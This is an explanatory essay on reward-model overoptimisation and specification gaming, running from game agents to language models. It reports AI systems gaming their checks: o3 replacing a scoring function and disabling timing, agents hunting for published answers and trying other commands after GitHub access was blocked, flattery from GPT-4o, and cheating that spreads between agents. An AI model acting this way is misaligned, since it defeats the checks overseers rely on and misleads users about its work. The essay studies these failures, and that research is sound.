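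Meta did much the same for Llama 2. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both projects typically ran a new round every week, and Meta kept using its initial 1.5 million open-source comparisons throughout. Both companies followed the 2017 conclusion that feedback should be collected as the policy changes, but at the slower pace Ziegler's team had recommended. Neither company had released all its data and training details, so *RLHF Workflow* (2024) later provided an open recipe for such rounds using DPO.

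### How far a policy can push a frozen reward model

Plotting the rise and fall that Stiennon and colleagues saw would take an enormous number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

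The experiments optimised against the proxy in two ways. One was PPO, mostly with default settings and no KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy unchanged. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy is log n − (n−1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The gold score followed simple curves when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

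| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Position of the peak | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score back at its starting level | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |

The coefficient α describes the early gains and β how quickly they fade, and the two methods have different values of both. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, PPO peaks at about 7.4 nats and has lost all its gains by 55 nats. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

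Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula has had no such test, and it can't be right for very small changes, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α for PPO hardly changed. In the PPO example, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, while training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

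A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warned that other settings might give a different result.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Random noise in the proxy need not cause a fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal spread. An answer that the proxy scores two points above average then has an expected gold score one point above average, so the gold score still rises, but half as fast. If longer answers were always better in the training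 data, however, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Stiennon's larger reward model had a bias of this kind. When a labeler's edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

The PPO curve also gives a reason to keep collecting feedback. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. In the PPO example, four stages would raise the gold score at d = e from 1.36 to 3.24. This assumes that each new proxy is as good as the last and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption and expected the formula to fail for very short stages.

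Their gold judge was itself a GPT-3 model, like the proxies, and may have shared some of the proxies' mistakes. The experiment also could not include human labelers' errors, which would be a further source of overoptimisation. Stiennon and colleagues' smaller test provides the evidence that the fall also happens with real people.

### Revisions to the curve

Dropping the reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's PPO curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

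Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the problem as picking a winner from random draws. The largest of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and choosing it costs a divergence of about log n. The best possible gain therefore grows with the square root of the KL divergence, a pattern that the Bayesian account of RLHF had left unexplained. But M comparisons can only rank so many answers. Aouad and colleagues proved that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

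√( min(log M, K) )

where K is the divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has nothing reliable to work with. Extra data also pays off very slowly: ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 40%. For 5,000 comparisons, log M is 8.5 nats. Ziegler and colleagues had set targets of 6 and 10 nats for their style tasks with that many labels, though the theory is too rough for the match to mean much.

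Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It fitted far better than growth proportional to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy, a plain log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). The result still needs testing with human labels, and also with a policy changed by RL, because they only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model.

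In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge short stories and give their verdicts in words. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing a winner, and others gave only the answer. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed test set, but in seven of eight settings the answer-only judges trained policies that reached a higher gold rating. The average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters and 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy. Accuracy on a fixed test is thus a poor guide to how well a judge will work when a policy optimises against it.

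Larger judges mostly helped, even when they were bigger than the policy, which fits Gao's results. The advantage of answer-only judges is less certain. The gold model was also an answer-only judge, so it may have favoured stories from policies trained with that type of judge, and the two types of judge were trained differently. When another model compared the two sets of stories, it chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show a difference. In one setting, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak opened with the same line. The gold model compared only two stories at a time, so it could not penalise this repetition.

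Using several reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, can reduce overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies of such ensembles, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), which found that they reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Averaging the models' scores cancels errors that differ between models, but if every model overrates long answers, the average will too.

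### Scores from a program

For mathematics and code, a program can do the scoring, which restores much of what made game scores useful for training. A program that compares a final answer with the known one applies the same rule throughout training and needs almost no computation. Its scoring is no less accurate on unfamiliar text, so if the known answer is right, more optimisation should not make the share of correct answers start to fall, the kind of decline Gao and colleagues saw.

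Known answers and tests only partly restore a game-like score. A game comes with its scoring rule, but for a language model somebody has to supply the answer or write the tests, and many requests have neither. The check also covers very little of what the model wrote. A program that checks only the last line gives full marks to the AIME solution in which two errors cancelled out. It also doesn't measure whether a reader could follow the argument, and it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. Proof checkers verify every step, but only for proofs in a formal language.

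Code tests check only a sample of a program's behaviour. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has an 82% chance of passing 20 tests with randomly chosen inputs. Passing them also doesn't show whether the code is secure or whether another programmer could maintain it. A model that can edit the tests may pass them without solving the task.

Rubrics extend this approach to tasks without a checkable answer. A rubric lists separate criteria, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction, and a language model marks each one. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues similarly suggested asking human labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, since two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both exist. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate coverage, accuracy and coherence separately, though only to evaluate finished models.

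RL still needs a single number, so someone has to decide how much each criterion in a rubric counts. An accurate but unreadable answer beats a clear one with a mistake if accuracy counts for two thirds of the total, and loses if accuracy counts for one third. A rubric at least puts that choice in writing, whereas labelers comparing two answers each make it for themselves. But the model that grades answers against the rubric is learned, as a reward model is, and a policy can overoptimise against it too.

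## How agents gamed their objectives in games and simulators

Even a reliable game score may not measure what a researcher wants. Agents were exploiting this gap years before anyone trained GPT-2 on human comparisons. In the DeepMind essay *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare it to a student who gets good marks by copying someone else's homework. Many papers call this reward hacking.

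### Measures that part from the goal

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on that score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

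Krakovna and colleagues call the targets a shaping reward, an extra reward that researchers give along the way to make a task easier to learn. OpenAI describes them as the game's own way of keeping score. If so, OpenAI reused a score that worked for human players, who already knew that the point of a race is to finish it, and nobody there wrote a bad reward.

The same thing happens without reinforcement learning. In digital evolution, a program scores many candidate designs with a "fitness function", copies the best with random changes, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers in the field. One of them, Krcah, bred simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by being tall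 towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, but the top scorers still didn't jump. Each had a heavy head on a long pole, and it kicked off and toppled head first so that its foot swung into the air.

Krakovna and colleagues give a similar example with a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. A better description of the goal would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily leave out one of these conditions because no person would think of violating it.

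### Flaws in the simulator

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues used PPO to train two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The hiders got a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. Agents could also grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they got no direct reward for doing so.

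After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After 75 million more, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million after that, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them. The researchers thought this would be the last stage, but by 380 million rounds, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box that an agent was holding moved with it. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before the seekers could use them.

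The technology site Packt Hub lists other exploits from the same project. Hiders exploited the simulator's contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders ran away with a box forever. Baker and colleagues gave agents a penalty of −10 for going too far outside the play area.

In a 1997 case from Lehman's collection, Feldt tried to evolve software to control the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. The goal was a quick, smooth stop, and the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator treated it as no stress at all.

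### Deceived judges

When human judgement replaces a written score, an agent can exploit the judge's mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand trained on human comparisons to grasp an object. The hand learned to sit between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators could not judge depth from the flat picture, and OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual guide. This behaviour doesn't require an intent to deceive, because evaluators preferred clips that looked like a grasp and training reinforced whatever produced them.

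People can also reward the wrong thing when they see the game clearly, because what they reward may differ from what the game scores. Ibarz and colleagues found that their human annotators for Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worth it for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

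### Learned rewards outside their data

Christiano and colleagues trained some Pong agents only on feedback collected early in training. These agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they could keep up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. An untrained agent loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably contained plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but very little about how to win a point.

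Ibarz and colleagues tested for the problem more directly by freezing the reward model from the end of a successful run and training a new agent on it from scratch. Across nine Atari games, the new agent never did significantly better than one whose reward model kept learning. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward climbed while its real score collapsed.

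Part of the cause was the timing of the learned rewards, which matched the game's score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. For instance, if a reward model gives credit slightly too early, an agent may be able to collect it repeatedly without finishing the action that earns points.

Agents gamed the reward model persistently only when it was frozen. When its training continued, an exploit that became common also appeared in the clips shown to the annotator, who could mark it down. Scores still dropped temporarily in some runs, especially when labels contained mistakes. This is encouraging, but most of the labels came from a simulated judge that had access to the true score. Fresh feedback from people helps only if they recognise the exploit, and in the robot hand example they did not.

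### Sorting the cases

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed six sources of such failures before OpenAI published the boat example. Schulman and Christiano, who co-wrote it, led the 2017 papers on PPO and on learning from human preferences, respectively, so some of the people who built these methods had thought about how they might fail. In the paper's running example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for how much bleach it uses can pour bleach down the drain.

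The table matches five of the paper's six sources with the causes in DeepMind's essay.

| Mechanism | Cases | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Krakovna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measure parts from the goal | Boat, jumping creatures, Lego block | Goodhart's law: a good measure stops being good once it becomes a target | Poor reward shaping; incomplete description of the outcome |
| A flaw in the simulator | Box surfing, aircraft cable | Complicated systems, which have more places for bugs | Simulator bugs |
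| A deceived judge | Robot hand | Partially observed goals | Errors in human feedback |
| A learned reward outside its data | Pong volleys, frozen reward models | Abstract rewards, which neural networks have to learn | Poor generalisation of the reward model |
| Interference with the measurement | Deleted target files | Environmental embedding: the reward is computed somewhere an agent might reach | Reward tampering |

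The sixth source is feedback loops. An advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them even more popular, so clicks stop measuring which adverts are useful. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats this as a special case of Goodhart's law.

GenProg is an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software. In one experiment, its score depended on how closely a repaired program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and with nothing left to compare against, the test gave every candidate a perfect score. In another experiment, GenProg had to fix a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted.

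Lehman's collection also describes programs that evolved to behave differently under test. Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test's fixed inputs and stop copying when they appeared. When Ofria varied the inputs, the programs began to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped them up, so some passed the test and then ran fast. "Concrete Problems" suggests planting deliberate loopholes as "trip wires" to catch gaming, and warns that a capable agent might recognise them as traps, but Ofria's programs evaded his test without any ability to reason.

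*AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses only two categories, a flawed reward and an environment with too few constraints, because the first calls for rewriting the reward and the second for fixing the environment. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. In hide-and-seek, for example, the environment didn't limit the play area, and the researchers fixed this by adding a penalty to the reward.

### What happened as agents became more capable

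"Concrete Problems" predicted that gaming would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They kept a faulty objective fixed, made the agent more capable, and tracked both the *proxy reward* it trained on and the *true reward* they cared about.

Pan and colleagues used four environments. In the first, the agent controlled a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the second, it set the level of social distancing in a simulated epidemic based on data from Austin, Texas. In the third, it played Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river, and in the fourth, it gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. They wrote nine faulty rewards of three types. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a concept wrongly, and one measured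 the right thing in too small an area. They then varied the number of parameters in the agent's networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | Type | True reward fell? | Sharp change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
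| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Area | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses medical risk in place of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

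The clearest case is a car joining a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the car, which slowed the others slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to keep it stopped on the ramp. Suppose there are ten cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges, all 11 travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other ten travel at 25, and the average speed rises to 22.7. But if the stopped car takes ten minutes to finish a one-kilometre trip, the average journey time rises from 50 seconds to 91.

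Pan and colleagues call such a jump a *phase transition*. A developer who extrapolated the trend from the smaller networks would have expected the car to keep merging.

They also checked whether the proxies were bad measures. In most cases, proxy and true reward had a clear positive correlation, which was lower after training than near the start but still high. Good agreement on ordinary behaviour therefore did not protect against gaming. Other ways of making agents more capable had similar effects. In Riverraid, under the proxy that penalised jerky movement too little, larger networks did no harm, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward, which had at first risen along with the proxy.

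Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward, while the three traffic failures are harder to dispute. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible illness could cause unrest. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin. The true reward was the patient's expected cost, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so the extra insulin saves money only if fewer than about 4,200 units prevent one visit. Many patients would accept a higher bill for a lower risk.

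Greater capability can also help, as it did in Riverraid. When agents were penalised for shooting, larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned more points in the real game. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start, where it stayed safe without firing. More capability makes things worse when the best way to maximise the proxy is bad for the goal, which is not true of every faulty proxy.

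Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They measured how often a detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, where guessing would score 50%. None of the detectors worked on every task. One scored 88.9% on a traffic task but 45.2% on the epidemic task. Another scored 88.1% on the epidemic task but 57.1% on a different traffic task.

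### How much the evidence shows

A collection of anecdotes shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions and called them a "greatest hits" collection. DeepMind's list, which had about 60 examples in 2020, also relied on people sending in cases they noticed. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. Pan and colleagues found failures in five of nine cases, but they made every reward faulty on purpose, so their result doesn't show how common such failures are either.

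*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) tried to measure how often agents game their objectives. Experts found gaming in 21.3% of 2,156 episodes. The rate was 28.7% on Atari and 16.2% on MuJoCo's simulated robots, and fewer than 4% of the cases were critical. A larger set gave a similar figure, but it was labelled by automatic detectors, and the paper warns that this reasoning may be circular. The rates also depend on the tasks and on what counts as gaming. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped Lego block with Move 37, which astonished experts and helped DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo win. Both were unexpected ways to reach a goal, and they say no objective test separates gaming from ingenuity.

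Many of the failures were also easy to fix. Programmers corrected physics bugs, OpenAI drew white lines, and GenProg's users rewrote their tests. "Concrete Problems" says that developers of simple systems can often correct such faults without much harm. But Krcah's first repair led to a second exploit. Punch, another contributor to Lehman's collection, used an evolutionary program to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms in the same place. When the physicists changed their model to forbid this, the program broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

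Somebody also has to notice an exploit before it can be fixed. Krcah's scores looked like a breakthrough until the creatures appeared on screen, and Feldt became suspicious only because the solutions were too good. Real machines don't have simulator bugs, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that designers will also make wrong assumptions about the real world. For example, a program that manages traffic might find a security hole in the road network's software that the program's designers had never considered.

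These problems did not depend on one algorithm, which is the best reason to expect them outside games. Evolution, PPO, A2C and deep Q-learning all produced them, in tasks as different as boat racing and software repair, so changing the learning method would not remove a fault in the objective.

### Predictions to check

This work left several predictions that later systems could confirm or refute.

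- **Complexity.** "Concrete Problems" expected gaming to become more common with more complex agents and environments, and more severe with complicated rewards and longer tasks. It would be wrong if more capable systems gamed comparable objectives less often.
- **Better algorithms.** Krakovna and colleagues expected small errors in an objective to matter more as algorithms improved, because a strong algorithm can find intricate solutions that a weak one misses. Pan and colleagues added that the change could come suddenly.
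- **Human judges.** OpenAI said in 2017 that its method could be only as good as the evaluators' sense of what looks right. Deception should therefore be worst on tasks that evaluators find hard to judge.
- **Learned rewards.** Agents should exploit a frozen reward model, and fresh feedback should stop them, as it did on Atari.
- **Tampering.** Agents that can act widely enough should sometimes interfere with the measurement itself. Krakovna and colleagues included the user's preferences in this, since a system could influence people to want things that are easier to provide.
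- **Remedies.** In 2016 OpenAI suggested that human demonstrations, or a very small amount of human feedback, might have stopped the boat from going in circles. If that holds more widely, systems trained with both should game their objectives much less.

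## How language models gamed theirs, and how far games had foretold it

### Copied sentences and a flipped sign

The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 mostly copied whole sentences from the Reddit posts and news articles they were summarising. OpenAI had asked labelers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied before RL, and its copied summaries were accurate, so training made copying more common.

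Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 were accurate for Reddit posts and 29 for news. For a model with only supervised fine-tuning, which paraphrased more and often swapped names, the counts were 8 and 19. But labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues did not think accuracy alone could explain that, and suspected that labelers were mainly looking for copied text. The robot hand that only seemed to hold an object exploited a similar gap between what its judges wanted and what they could easily check, but most of the copied summaries were accurate.

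In the same project, a bug introduced by a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed natural while the model was trained to be as negative as possible. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

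The model did what the code rewarded, so this was not specification gaming. A Breakout agent with a reversed score would just miss the ball, but a pretrained model can already write fluently in almost any style, so a mistake in its objective can produce competent bad behaviour overnight.

### Length, flattery and goblins

Reward models for text, like the frozen ones on Atari, gave higher scores to features nobody had meant to reward, often length. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model undervalued edits that shortened a summary, so a policy could score better by writing more. Rewards computed by a loosely written program have the same weakness. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a film quote anywhere in the output, and added a length penalty to stop them from scoring by "rambling".

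A fault of this kind reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. A small shift in weights can make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 1. If users' ratings count for 40% of the total, the candid answer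 scores higher, 0.80 to 0.76. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer does, 0.80 to 0.75.

The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that training had just begun to reward.

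This is the weakness in human evaluators that OpenAI had warned about in 2017. The closest case from games is Pong, where annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Pong has a score to check the annotators against, but no score can settle whether users who prefer flattery are wrong about which answers serve them well, so developers have to judge that themselves.

A more harmless habit was ChatGPT's growing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors over several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward for an optional personality called Nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to favour answers that mentioned the creatures over other answers to the same problem. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as ChatGPT's other responses.

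The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. OpenAI also found many mentions of them in the model-written text it used for supervised fine-tuning, which could have reinforced the habit. Fresh feedback revealed the fault, as it had on Atari, but by then the habit had reached GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data.

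### Passing tests without doing the task

Checkable tasks avoid the quirks of a learned reward, but a model that can run code may be able to access the checker. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives examples from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer the grader had already computed, returned it, and disabled part of the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time. On another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success. GenProg, the software-repair program, had similarly deleted the files that held the correct output.

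METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, one of its sets of tasks, but in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. On one RE-Bench task, it occurred at some point in every run. METR suggests the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function there, or because the tasks were harder. METR also searched the two sets in different ways, which could explain part of the gap, and it thinks it may have missed many cases.

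Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured gaming more systematically in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings, five unrelated to coding, in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service agent must send every customer a link to rate the conversation, but can protect its rating by leaving out the link when a customer is angry. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time.

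They also compared four pairs of open models before and after RL for reasoning. Gaming increased in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 43% in settings without coding and 301% in coding settings. This is good evidence that RL contributes to gaming, and that the effect extends beyond the mathematics and code on which developers mostly train. The comparison probably overstates the change in willingness to cheat, because some of the models without this RL could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also cite Anthropic, which said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code that worked only for the inputs in the tests, partly because RL had rewarded such code.

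The workarounds became more elaborate in 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that looked for published answers to their tests. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some commands for reaching GitHub, a site where programmers share code, its agents tried others. In June, the software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

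### Models that could describe the intent

The CoastRunners agent had no information that boats in a race are supposed to finish it. METR argues that this explanation no longer holds for language models. It asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip program followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its exploits matched what users wanted.

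METR then changed the instructions for one task and ran o3 20 times with each version. Rogero's survey reproduces the results.

| Added to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With so few runs, the differences could easily be due to chance, but none of the instructions stopped the behaviour. METR's human testers had money at stake and could also have cheated, yet METR knew of only one who had done anything similar. METR acknowledges one possible defence, that o3 treated the tasks as puzzles in which any solution counts, and says the model could probably detect that even the Alzheimer's version was artificial.

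Instructions have since had more effect on at least one model. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks with no honest solution.

| Impossible tasks | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, told not to cheat | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 37.5% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
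| Using a computer's graphical interface | 13.3% | 3.8% | 24.0% | 31.6% |

Telling Mythos Preview not to cheat cut its cheating rate by almost half on coding and by more than two thirds on the graphical tasks. Opus 4.6 cheated more often on the graphical tasks when told not to. So a model that can state a rule won't necessarily follow it, and how far it does varies with the model and the task. This question couldn't arise with game agents, because nobody could explain a rule to them.

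### From cheating to other misconduct

In November 2025 Anthropic published evidence that learning to cheat in training can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. It followed a model from pretraining through RL on coding tasks from its own production training, and found that models that discovered exploits in those tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, describes Anthropic's design and studies the same effect outside a company's production training. The three released their code so that others could check the work.

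According to Rogero, the misconduct included deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. RLHF removed it from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested such a model only in conversation could have concluded that the problem was gone.

Anthropic had more success changing the instructions. In a method called *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model may still learn the exploit, but it is then following instructions. On this account, training no longer strengthens a general tendency to disobey. Rogero notes that researchers do not understand well why the method works and that others have since found gaps in it. Anthropic recommends it only alongside other safeguards.

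Researchers could hardly have foreseen this from games. An agent trained on Breakout could only play Breakout, so an exploit had no other behaviour to affect. A language model uses the same weights to write code, give advice and help with safety research, so an exploit learned in one task can affect the others. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality in much the same way, with milder consequences.

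### Cheating that passes between agents

In digital evolution, exploits spread because the program copied the winners. Agents built on language models can also pick up an exploit by reading each other's work, with no further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The rules forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish.

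All the agents in the experiments below used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. In most of the experiments, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code.

| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
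| Network of 256 agents, no neighbour cheating | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

Seeing another agent's cheat could lead an agent to cheat by showing it how to beat the test or by suggesting that cheating is allowed. Vaid's results support both explanations. A third of agents used a cheat that the reviewer had nearly always rejected, so the method was useful to them even without approval. But the same cheat spread much further when it was labelled "accepted". Vaid also told some agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of these 68 agents, 30 cheated without seeing another agent's cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and had not been told this. This fits METR's suspicion that showing o3 the scoring function encouraged the model to exploit it.

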